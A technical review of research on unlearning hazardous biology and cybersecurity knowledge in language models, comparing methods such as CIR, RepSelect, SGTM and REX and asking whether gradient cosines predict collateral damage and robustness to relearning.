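Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, tested two ways to filter an update for unlearning "The capital of France is Paris". Ideally the update would also unlearn the paraphrase "France's capital is Paris" but leave "The capital of Spain is Madrid" alone. They used a third fact, the capital of Italy, to decide which parts of the update to remove. The harm to the Spanish fact was 33% as large as the effect on the paraphrase when they filtered individual weights,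 and 5% as large when they removed whole rows and columns.

The Italian and Spanish facts disturbed many of the same rows and columns, but different weights within them. A filter built from one set therefore missed much of the harm to the other. This demonstration covers part of one matrix and a handful of facts, so the exact percentages matter less than the pattern.

CIR removes common directions in the activations and output gradients, even when a direction spans many rows or columns. Sondej and Yang tested it on 112 biology and 165 cybersecurity questions with Llama-3.1-8B. After further training on related facts, accuracy was down 80 times as much with CIR as with the best baseline on biology, and 30 times as much on cybersecurity. They had stopped CIR when the loss on general text rose by 0.1%, but allowed the baselines a 3% rise. The ratio of 80 is less impressive than it looks, because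 accuracy can't fall by more than 100 points, so the baseline can have lowered it by at most 1.25 points.

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) report an independent test that is easier to interpret in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*. They added CIR to RMU and to MLP breaking, which uses a loss that pushes the outputs of feed-forward layers away from their original directions. The first two columns for each subject give accuracy on hazardous questions.

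| Method | Cyber: after unlearning | Cyber: after further training | Cyber: MMLU | Biology: after unlearning | Biology: after further training | Biology: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6 | – | 65.1 | 64.0 | – | 65.1 |
| RMU | 28.7 | 54.6 | 52.8 | 26.7 | 49.8 | 45.5 |
| RMU with CIR | 28.0 | 50.5 | 64.1 | 27.9 | 47.6 | 63.7 |
| MLP breaking | 27.3 | 55.8 | 61.8 | 29.9 | 58.8 | 58.7 |
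| MLP breaking with CIR | 20.2 | 37.2 | 65.0 | 22.1 | 29.7 | 64.8 |

Using CIR with RMU recovered nearly all of the lost MMLU score and left forgetting almost unchanged, so most of the damage to general ability was avoidable. But much of the hazardous knowledge still came back, so preserving general ability does not ensure that the knowledge is removed durably.

### How much two simple facts overlap

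The group's latest method, RepSelect, starts from the same problem. Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026), in *RepSelect*, report the cosine between the gradient for unlearning "The capital of France is Paris" and the gradients for other facts in Llama-3.2-1B. Sondej and Yang's earlier version of the measurement gives the individual values:

| Other sentence | Cosine |
|---|---|
| The capital of Spain is Madrid | 0.84 |
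| The French fact in German | 0.54 |
| The French fact in Spanish | 0.48 |
| The French fact in Russian | 0.16 |
| The French fact in Portuguese | 0.04 |
| Salt contains sodium | 0.10 |
| The library is quiet | −0.01 |

The original fact's gradient overlapped far more with that of a different fact phrased the same way than with that of the same fact in Portuguese. In this case, the cosine mostly reflected phrasing. Sondej and Yang describe the first result as unlearning the Spanish fact 84% as strongly, which is accurate to first order only if the two gradients have the same length.

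Hazardous and harmless biology sentences may overlap for similar reasons. A question about a dangerous virus and a question about a vaccine can share vocabulary and sentence structure, and the model has to recognise that both are about virology.

### The strongest components of the forget set

RepSelect looks for shared directions with principal components. It takes the activations for every token in a text, subtracts their average, and finds the direction along which they vary most, which is the first component. Each later component is the direction of greatest variation perpendicular to all the earlier ones. The variance along a component measures how strongly that text uses it.

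Sondej, Yang and Mahdi found the components of the hazardous biology text, then measured how much of the variance in ordinary biology text lay along them. They report that the 50 strongest account for 36.4% in Llama. This figure probably comes from Llama-3.2-3B and not the larger Llama-3.1-8B used in the main experiments. The figure they give alongside it for the top ten, 14.7%, matches their results for the smaller model. In one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, even the top 100 account for only about 14%:

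| Components, strongest first | Share of forget variance | Share of retain variance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 19.3% | 4.5% | 4.3 |
| 11–30 | 9.4% | 3.6% | 2.6 |
| 31–100 | 14.0% | 6.3% | 2.2 |
| 101–300 | 17.2% | 9.8% | 1.8 |
| 300–400 | 5.0% | 3.6% | 1.4 |

Ordinary text uses each of the top ten components about 13 times as much as each of the weakest ones in the table, so changing the top ten is likely to do more damage. This supports calling them shared.

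It is less clear that the weak components are specific to hazardous knowledge, as the paper claims. RepSelect in effect uses "specific" to mean "rarely used". The ratio of use on hazardous text to use on ordinary text is highest for the strongest components. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) scores individual weights by a ratio of this kind, because nearly every weight matters somewhat to both kinds of text. By that standard, the strongest components would be the most specific.

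The examples are mixed too. In Llama-3.2-3B, the strongest components correspond to broad terms such as "virus" and "RNA", while a weak one responds to a laboratory technique for a single virus strain. But in Qwen3-8B, one of the sentences that most activates the component with the same number only classifies the whooping cough pathogen as a bacterium.

### Damping the common directions

RepSelect first trains a temporary LoRA adapter to bring out the unwanted behaviour. It then adds up the unlearning gradient over the whole forget set without changing the original weights. For each feed-forward matrix, it finds the gradient's singular values s_i and their input directions v_i. These directions overlap by 65% with the leading principal components of the activations, so they are a reasonable substitute, and they take less memory to compute.

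The method damps the 512 largest components. For an activation a, the formula is

a′ = a − Σ (1 − s_min/s_i) (a · v_i) v_i

where s_min is the smallest of the 512 sizes. The part of a along v_i shrinks to s_min/s_i of its original length. With three components of sizes 10, 2 and 1, an activation with coordinates (5, 4, 3) becomes (0.5, 2, 3).

RepSelect damps the output gradients in the same way, so the reduction applies twice. A component of size s_i in the weight gradient ends up with size s_min²/s_i. In the example, the sizes change from 10, 2 and 1 to 0.1, 0.5 and 1, and the largest component's share of the gradient's squared length falls from 95% to less than 1%. RepSelect then removes the adapter and applies the damped gradient in a single step.

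Discarding the strongest part of the forgetting signal can allow more unlearning for the same rise in retain loss, if following the weaker part raises that loss only slightly. Suppose moving a distance x along a direction lowers the unlearning objective by fx and raises the retain loss by ½cx². Let f = 10 and c = 1,000 for a common direction, and f = 1 and c = 1 for a rare one. If the retain loss may rise by at most 0.005, a step along the full gradient lowers the unlearning objective by about 0.03, while a step along the rare direction alone lowers it by 0.1.

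Bach and colleagues use inverse curvature for the same reason. Sondej, Yang and Mahdi apply this reasoning to a variant that finds the directions in ordinary text and divides by the squares of the sizes. They now recommend this variant, which was the best or close to the best on every model and forget set they tried. It also avoids assuming that whatever is common in the hazardous text is also common elsewhere.

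### Results at matched disruption

Sondej, Yang and Mahdi stopped each method once the modified model's predictions on Wikipedia text had diverged from the original model's by 0.01, equivalent to a rise in loss of about 0.4%. The table gives results for hazardous biology in Llama-3.1-8B. The last two columns show how many words of a reference text appear in the model's writing. UNDIAL trains a model towards adjusted versions of its own predictions.

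| Method | Probability per token of the hazardous answer | Words of the hazardous answer, after further training | Words of ordinary biology text |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 16.0% | 28.3% | 31.3% |
| GradDiff | 14.4% | 27.3% | 31.3% |
| NPO | 13.6% | 25.2% | 30.7% |
| SimNPO | 16.0% | 28.5% | 31.3% |
| RMU | 15.9% | 27.9% | 31.1% |
| UNDIAL | 14.0% | 25.7% | 30.7% |
| RepSelect | 1.7% | 16.9% | 30.8% |

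RepSelect removed far more hazardous knowledge than the other methods and did about as well as they did on ordinary biology text. Its MMLU score was 63.8, against 64.0 for the original model. In a separate comparison, after further training on related facts, the probability of the hazardous answer was 3.8% for RepSelect, 14.8% for NPO and 16.8% for a model that had not undergone unlearning. Across three models and five forget sets, RepSelect's reduction after further training was 4 to 40 times that of the best baseline, with a median of 10.

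The baselines had forgotten very little under this limit, so the table doesn't show that they forgot and then relearned. Sondej, Yang and Mahdi therefore repeated the test with limits from 0.003 to 0.3. The baselines never lowered the probability after further training below 11%, while RepSelect lowered it to 0.5% at the loosest limit.

At that point RepSelect also did serious damage. In this set of tests, the original model scored 71.3 on MMLU. RepSelect stayed between 68.7 and 70.4 at limits up to 0.03, then fell to 61.4 at 0.1 and 49.4 at 0.3. The baselines stayed between 68 and 72 at every limit. At least at the looser limits, methods that caused the same disruption on Wikipedia text caused different losses of general ability.

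There is good evidence that the choice of directions matters. Without damping, the same procedure failed to produce forgetting within the original limit. Updates confined to weaker components generally produced more forgetting that lasted longer, although for Qwen3.5-9B, updates confined to stronger components initially worked better on one forget set of harmful tendencies.

Xiao, Xu and colleagues' method removes the strongest components from the representations used in the unlearning loss. As a control, they instead removed the same number of middle-ranked or random directions. After further training, accuracy on hazardous cybersecurity questions was 31.6% when they removed the strongest components, 36.9% for middle-ranked ones and 37.6% for random ones. MMLU scores were nearly identical, so the lower accuracy depended on which directions they removed.

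### What this means for the cosine

A single cosine combines a shared component with a specific one. Suppose the gradients for a hazardous fact and a harmless fact are

g_A = c + s_A

g_B = c + s_B

where c is the shared part and the three parts are perpendicular to one another. Then

cosine = |c|² / ( |g_A| |g_B| )

If both gradients have length 1 and their cosine is 0.84, the shared part accounts for 84% of each gradient's squared length. The specific part, s_A, accounts for the other 16% and has length 0.4. A step along s_A lowers the unlearning objective without affecting the harmless fact, to first order. This step must be 2.5 times as long as a step along g_A to make the same progress, so curvature may become a problem. The two facts are still separable, even though the cosine makes them look almost identical.

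A better diagnostic would measure overlap before and after removing the shared directions. Researchers could estimate these directions from a third set of texts on the same subject, remove them from both gradients, and report how much of the forget gradient remains and its cosine with what remains of the retain gradient. If a substantial part of the forget gradient remains and the cosine is near zero, selective unlearning looks promising. If the cosine stays high, the facts to be forgotten and those to be retained share more than phrasing and subject matter.

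The remainder will often be small and needs checking on fresh batches. It is still unknown whether this second cosine would predict collateral damage. The RepSelect experiments show that damped updates do less harm for the same amount of forgetting, but they don't test whether the cosine predicts that harm.

### Limits of the evidence

The main limit on disruption used Wikipedia text, which contains little specialised virology. The ordinary biology test is more relevant, but it used only 57 web passages, and even the original model reproduced less than a third of their words. A model could lose detailed knowledge of how vaccines work without much change in that score. The weak components might hold this kind of detail, since specialised harmless knowledge is rare in general text too. A stronger test would use questions about legitimate virology that are as detailed as the hazardous ones.

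The hazardous facts were also unusually easy to isolate. Sondej, Yang and Mahdi started from a version of WMDP that leaves out questions testing skills, kept the questions with short answers, and used a language model to write brief sentences stating each fact. This left 189 biology questions, 95 of which were used for evaluation. The forget set included the facts behind all 189, so the experiment shows that RepSelect can erase facts a developer has listed, but not that it would also erase related hazardous facts.

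Practical skills may be harder to separate because they combine many pieces of ordinary knowledge. Sondej and Yang expect the same difficulty with harmful tendencies, whose representations are often common in ordinary text. Consistent with this, RepSelect lowered the probability of harmful answers about animal abuse in Llama-3.1-8B only from 15.6% to 12.8%, and further training raised it to 17.8%.

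If a forgotten answer returns after training on different facts, the model must have kept some of the information. Failure to return is weaker evidence that the information is gone, because another method might still recover it. *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (2026) gives an example from classifiers. Accuracy on a forgotten class fell to 0%, yet the class remained much easier to recover from the internal representations than from those of a model retrained without it.

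A model could permanently lose hazardous virology and vaccine science together, so durable forgetting doesn't show that the two are separable. To judge separability, a developer needs to measure how much hazardous knowledge stays lost and how much neighbouring knowledge survives.

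## Checking the score against models built to be more or less entangled

Unlearning a few dozen subjects in one model, the test proposed earlier, could show whether the conflict score ranks deletion requests correctly, but not that entanglement causes the damage, because subjects differ in other ways too. For example, a model may know one subject better than another. Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, found that most unlearning methods did worse on images that a classifier had memorised, meaning images it would probably have mislabelled if it had not been trained on them. CAST's correlations have a similar weakness, since its groups of attention heads may also differ in ways other than their scores.

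A better check keeps the forget data, the retain data and the unlearning method fixed, and changes only how entangled the model is. A useful score should be worst for the models that lose the most retained capability during unlearning. Building these models requires control over where a network learns each subject.

### Controlling where a network learns a subject

Gradient routing, from Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, provides this control by choosing which weights each piece of text may change. Their procedure for removing a subject has three steps:

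1. Add new neurons to some layers of an untrained model.
2. Train the model on everything, but on text about the chosen subject reduce or reverse the learning of the original neurons in those layers, so that the new neurons do most of the learning.
3. Delete the new neurons and fine-tune briefly on the text to keep.

They tried this on a model with 0.7 billion weights, routing 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "PCR", to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on hazardous biology text and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so the deletion alone wasn't selective. After 32 steps of repair on web text and a short retraining on two hazardous passages, the loss was still 0.18 higher on the hazardous text and 0.03 higher on the web text. Virology was therefore somewhat separate from the model's other capabilities, but the deleted neurons had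 clearly contributed to those too.

Selective gradient masking (SGTM), from Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, deals with this problem by also training the rest of the network to work alone. In their main experiment, they trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and reserved a small set of "biology weights" in every layer: one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward neurons. They treated three groups of text differently:

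| Training text | Forward pass | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Articles labelled as biology | Whole network | Biology weights only |
| A random tenth of the other text | Biology weights set to zero | All the other weights |
| The remaining nine-tenths | Whole network | All weights |

For a biology article, the program computes the full gradient and then keeps only the entries for the biology weights. Cloud and colleagues instead blocked gradients at the activations, which also alters the gradients that reach earlier layers. After training, setting the biology weights to zero removes the model's knowledge of biology.

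Updates from the first two groups cannot conflict, because they change different weights and so their inner product is zero. The full gradients of the finished model may still conflict. A biology article may have a large gradient in the other weights, and an ordinary unlearning method would use that gradient.

### Why unlabelled text ends up in the same weights

Labels always miss some relevant text. An article about hospitals may explain how bacteria spread but have no label, so training on it can change any weight. Cloud and colleagues propose that the reserved weights still absorb much of this material because training on labelled text builds useful features in them. Those features also respond to related unlabelled text and help predict it, which leaves less error for the other weights to correct.

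In one experiment, they routed only the token "California" to a single dimension of a model's activations. The output tokens most aligned with that dimension later included "Oregon", "Sacramento" and "Texas", which they had not routed.

Shilov and colleagues measured the effect in small models trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the language to remove. In one run, a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, had no label. After they removed the Spanish weights, the model did about as well on Spanish as an ordinary model whose training text included only 965,000 Spanish tokens. The leak was smaller in larger models, although the largest had just 64 million weights.

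Shilov and colleagues also compared gradient lengths. Unlabelled Spanish text had much longer gradients in the Spanish weights than English text did, as expected from absorption. In the other weights, the two languages had gradients of similar length, so gradient length doesn't explain why so little Spanish ended up there. They suggest that gradient direction matters and leave that question to future work.

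### What removal costs

Shilov and colleagues compared SGTM with two data filters on Wikipedia. The weak filter left out biology articles, and the strict one also left out articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The SGTM model was worse at biology than either filtered model at any given loss on general text. It also learned more slowly, and its final loss on general text matched that of an ordinary model trained with about 5% less compute. Its final loss on the neighbouring subjects was between those of the two filtered models.

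The removal was also hard to undo. Fine-tuning on a mixture that was half biology took 350 steps to restore the original biology loss in the SGTM model, the same as for the strict filter, compared with only 50 for a model unlearned with RMU. This may be partly because the SGTM model was slightly weaker overall. When Shilov and colleagues compared it with a weakly filtered model that had trained for less time and was equally good on general text, the two recovered at a similar rate in the later stages.

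*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) extends the approach to several removable modules in one model, each trained on its own kind of data. All these methods must be used from the start of training.

### Moving hazardous knowledge out of a finished model

Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, tried to do the same for models that already contain the knowledge. They used mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer has many small feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Their method, REX, works like this:

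1. In every layer, find the eight experts that hazardous text uses most in excess of ordinary text. Copy them as new, removable experts and weaken the originals.
2. Train on both kinds of text. Hazardous text changes only the new experts, and ordinary text changes only the old ones, with the new ones switched off. Both also train the router, and extra losses steer hazardous tokens towards the new experts.
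3. Delete the new experts, then apply a light round of RMU to what is left.

The results for Intern-S2, one of the three models tested, show how much each part contributed. The further training used 250 million tokens of ordinary instruction data with the life-science parts removed.

| Version of Intern-S2 | Hazardous biology | Hazardous biology after further training | MMLU before further training |
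|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.4 | 84.5 | 85.0 |
| New experts deleted | 64.3 | – | 82.3 |
| RMU only | 33.3 | 81.0 | 84.5 |
| New experts deleted, then RMU | 29.6 | 64.6 | 81.0 |

Deleting the new experts removed less than a third of the accuracy above guessing, so the old experts and the shared weights still held most of the answers. Jin and colleagues' main result, a 48.4-point drop on another model, Qwen3.5, compares the final model with the same model after they put the new experts back. It shows that the new experts held the knowledge, but not that it was stored only there.

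They also report a better durability figure, 55.0% instead of 64.6%, from keeping the new experts during the further training and deleting them afterwards. A developer can do this before release, but someone who downloads the public model doesn't have those experts, so 64.6% is the better guide to what happens after release.

Most of the lost general ability was in subjects close to the hazardous material. On the ten biology and health subjects in MMLU, the full method scored 68.2% and RMU alone scored 85.8%. On everything else the two were within a point. But further training brought back nearly all the hazardous knowledge after RMU alone. Jin and colleagues conclude that RMU merely suppressed the answers, which seems right. A small loss in neighbouring subjects can therefore mean that little knowledge was removed, so a calibration should also check how well the removal holds up under further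 training.

REX doesn't include the models needed to calibrate the score, because its three models differ in design and training, and none comes in more and less entangled versions.

### Six models with graded separation

Wybitul and colleagues trained six models to be more or less entangled, using the same architecture as Shilov and colleagues' Wikipedia model and the same 3.7 billion tokens. They used SGTM to change how the models represent biology, but never deleted the biology weights. They turned SGTM on for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of training, and trained normally before that. They didn't switch it on at random moments because absorption would then have separated biology strongly even if SGTM was active for only a small percentage of training.

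To check that the models differed, they took 1,024 test passages from each domain and averaged each passage's final-layer activations into one vector. They then compared the biology vectors with those from the retain set in three ways:

- The variance entanglement score, which Zhao and colleagues introduced, divides the spread within the two groups by the distance between their means.
- Maximum mean discrepancy compares the two whole distributions, not just their means.
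- The sliced Wasserstein distance measures how far one group would have to move to match the other, averaged over many random directions.

All three measures showed more separation as the share of SGTM training grew. The largest jump came between 40% and 60%, so the six models fall roughly into two groups of three. Articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment, which SGTM treated like any other non-biology text, also separated from the retain set, but only a quarter to a third as much as biology did. Wybitul and colleagues suspect that this was due to absorption of the biology in those articles.

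They then unlearned biology from every model with three methods, none of which used information about how the models were trained. They tried four to six settings for each method, with five random seeds each, and compared how much the retain loss had risen when the biology loss had risen by 0.4. The last two columns compare the three most separated models with the one trained without SGTM.

| Method | How it works | Cost on retained text | Cost on neighbouring subjects |
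|---|---|---|---|
| WGA | Raises the loss on biology text, mostly on tokens the model predicts confidently | About 4 times lower | About 4 times lower |
| WDR | Trains on the retain set while pushing the weights away from where they started | About 1.3 times lower | Lower, but within the error |
| RMU | Pushes activations on biology text towards random directions | About 4 times lower | No clear order |

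The WGA result is the strongest. WGA damaged the ordinary model most at every level of forgetting, and the amount of damage split the models into the same two groups as the separation measures did. For WDR, the differences on retained text were also within the error. RMU did so little damage to any model that its fourfold difference is between very small numbers, and the model with 20% SGTM did about as well as the most separated ones. The small damage from RMU may also be why no order appeared on the neighbouring subjects, which none of the methods tried to protect.

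This is the best evidence so far that entanglement makes unlearning harder, because the text and the unlearning methods were the same throughout. However, Wybitul and colleagues note that SGTM may have changed other properties of the models besides entanglement. For example, SGTM is designed to concentrate biology knowledge in a few weights, which could make that knowledge easier to remove even if its representations overlapped with everything else. The models may also have differed in how much biology they knew, so the same rise of 0.4 could reflect different amounts of forgetting. There was only one model at each setting, so the five seeds capture variation in the unlearning but not in the original training.

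### Predicting damage from representations

The score from Zhao and colleagues shows what such measures can miss. In symbols it is

score = (V_r + V_f) / ( ½ [ |μ_r − μ|² + |μ_f − μ|² ] )

where V_r and V_f are the average squared distances of retained and forgotten examples from their own means, μ_r and μ_f, and μ is the mean of all the examples. Suppose each example has a single activation. If the retained examples are at 0 and 2 and the forgotten ones at 4 and 6, the score is 2/4, or 0.5. Moving the forgotten examples to 1 and 3 raises it to 8. But if the retained examples are at −3 and 3 and the forgotten ones at −1 and 1, the means coincide and the score is infinite, even though the two groups never mix.

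Zhao and colleagues chose forget sets with low, medium and high scores from a classifier's training images, and every unlearning method they tried did worse on the high-scoring sets. They varied the images and not the model, and they picked the images by distance from the average embedding, so the sets may also have differed in other ways, such as how typical the images were.

Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, studied models that generate images from text. Their coefficient κ is the share of a concept's region of activation space that other concepts also occupy. They derive a lower limit on the average change in the activations for other concepts:

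change ≥ κ (1 − ε) / L

Here ε is the highest probability that any prompt still produces the erased concept, and L limits how quickly the probability of producing a concept can change with the activations. The proof assumes that erasing horses must shift every activation in the horse region by some minimum amount. It also needs an assumption about how prompts are distributed, because even if donkeys cover 80% of the horse region, it doesn't follow that 80% of all other prompts fall there.

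In their tests, the most aggressive method preserved 32% of neighbouring images when it erased castles (κ = 0.27) and 2% when it erased dogs (κ = 0.89). The three concepts in between followed the predicted order. Across four methods and five more concepts, average preservation fell only from 65.0% to 58.8% as κ rose from 0.37 to 0.83. Preservation varied far more with the choice of method, ranging from 18.0% to 88.6% across the thirteen methods when averaged over the original five concepts.

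For language models, Su, Shah and Le (2026), in *PreUnlearn*, provide the baseline that a gradient score would have to beat. They built 100 forget sets from ten clusters of Wikipedia passages, unlearned each one separately, and measured the damage to the others. They then trained simple regression models to predict

damage ratio = log(rise in perplexity on other text) / log(rise in perplexity on the forget set)

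where perplexity is the exponential of the loss and each rise is a ratio of after to before. The predictors used only features of the text, such as its length and its position in an embedding space, and no gradients. The most informative feature was the distance between the centres of the two sets, with closer sets suffering more. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) reports the same pattern for individual retained examples.

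In tests on Llama-3.1-8B that held out each cluster in turn, the distance and similarity between the two centres gave rank correlations with actual damage of 0.43 for gradient ascent, 0.35 for NPO and 0.60 for UNDIAL. The full set of features gave 0.54, 0.56 and 0.59. Elsewhere Su and colleagues report 0.93 for gradient ascent, apparently from the same kind of test, and don't explain the difference. Even the lower figures are respectable for a method that doesn't change the weights.

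### Why gradients might do better or worse

These studies compare representations and do not measure gradient conflict. The two are related through the activations. With g for a token's error signal and a for its activation, the inner product of two tokens' gradients in a weight matrix is

(g₁ · g₂) (a₁ · a₂)

A representation measure reflects only the second factor, the activations. Two passages with identical activations but perpendicular error signals would therefore score as completely entangled, even though a small gradient step on one leaves the other's loss unchanged. In the linear regression that Dolgova and Stich studied, the error signal is a single number, so it can change only the size and sign of the overlap. In a deep network the error signal could matter a great deal, which is the main reason to expect a gradient score to predict more than a representation measure does.

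Representations have an advantage too. They don't shrink when the model has learned the text well, whereas gradients do, and short gradients are noisy.

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) measured both kinds of similarity to explain why forgotten answers return after further training. Training on text with the same sentence structure as the forgotten text brought back more of the answers than training on text about the same topic. The text with the same structure was also closer to the forgotten text by both measures, so the experiment can't show which measure is the better predictor.

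*Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (Liang and Li, 2025) comes closest to calibrating the gradient score, though it studies image classifiers. It compares two checkpoints of the same network, one from ordinary early stopping and one from much longer training, after a jump in test accuracy known as grokking. Liang and Li computed the cosine between the forget and retain gradients at each checkpoint, then applied the same unlearning methods to both. They used plain losses, so a high cosine means interference. The table covers a small convolutional network (CNN) and a larger ResNet, with 15% of the images in two classes to be forgotten. SCRUB trains a network to match its original on retained images and to disagree with it on forgotten ones.

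| Checkpoint | Cosine | Gradient ascent: forget accuracy lost | Gradient ascent: test accuracy lost | SCRUB: forget accuracy lost | SCRUB: test accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, early | 0.999 | 10.8 | 4.1 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| ResNet, grokked | 0.426 | 29.1 | 0.3 | 20.5 | −1.2 |
| CNN, early | 0.990 | 62.4 | 40.0 | 49.0 | 28.6 |
| CNN, grokked | 0.521 | 94.2 | 47.7 | 96.3 | 36.9 |

As the score would predict, the ResNet forgot more and its test accuracy dropped less once the cosine had fallen. The CNN's cosine fell almost as far, but unlearning badly damaged the model at both checkpoints, and the grokked version lost more test accuracy. The grokked version also forgot more and started with higher accuracy, so the comparison is hard to interpret.

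Even the ResNet result can't validate the score. The grokked networks classified every training image correctly, so their gradients were probably small, and batch noise may explain part of the drop in the cosine. Liang and Li don't report how well two gradients of the same loss agreed. A measure of overlap between the two sets' representations also fell, from 0.459 to 0.129, so the cosine may have added no information beyond that measure. With only two checkpoints per network, any property that changed during the extra training would fit the result equally well.

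### The missing test

None of these studies computed forget–retain cosines on a graded set of language models and compared them with the cost of unlearning. The models that Wybitul and colleagues trained would make this fairly easy. Their settings and seeds add up to 480 unlearning runs, so the expensive half of the experiment exists already. The remaining half needs a few gradients from each of six small models:

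1. Before any unlearning, compute the gradients of the plain loss on biology, on the retain set and on the neighbouring subjects, with several separate batches of each.
2. Correct the cosines for noise, and compare them with cosines between biology and text that has nothing to do with it.
3. Repeat the calculation layer by layer, and add a curvature score. The per-step threshold from Chen, Niu and colleagues, above which forgetting by a required amount must harm the retain set, could go in as well.
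4. For each unlearning method, test which measure best predicts the retain cost at equal forgetting: the gradient scores, the three separation measures or the simple distance between centres.

Six models, in two groups of three, are too few to show whether the gradient score predicts unlearning. A score with no connection to unlearning would place all the separated models below all the entangled ones one time in 20. The representation measures of separation already sort the groups correctly, so a gradient score that did the same would be no improvement. It would have to predict differences within the groups, or outcomes in cases where those measures fail. Testing that would require several training runs at each setting and subjects besides biology.

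The cosine may also fall simply because SGTM moves biology into a separate set of weights. The biology gradient may then be large where the retain gradient is small, which would shrink the cosine almost by construction. Some of the models should therefore keep biology in a few weights without separating its representations, if anyone can find a way to train them. Otherwise, a successful prediction could reflect where biology is stored rather than how entangled it is.

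Comparing the three unlearning methods helps check what the cosine measures. WGA follows a reweighted version of the biology gradient, so the cosine should predict its damage best. RMU uses biology text but a different loss, so the prediction should be weaker. WDR uses no biology text, so there is no direct reason for the cosine to predict its damage. If the cosine predicted the damage from all three equally well, it would probably be reflecting some general property of the models rather than the conflict that causes the damage.

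A positive result would still come from models with 254 million weights. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) has since applied routing to models with 8 billion weights in reinforcement learning and 32 billion in supervised fine-tuning. It did this by training small adapters on top of a frozen model. Researchers could build a graded set of models at that size in the same way, but only for behaviour or knowledge that the frozen model doesn't already have. Hazardous biology learned in pretraining would stay in the frozen weights, as entangled as before.
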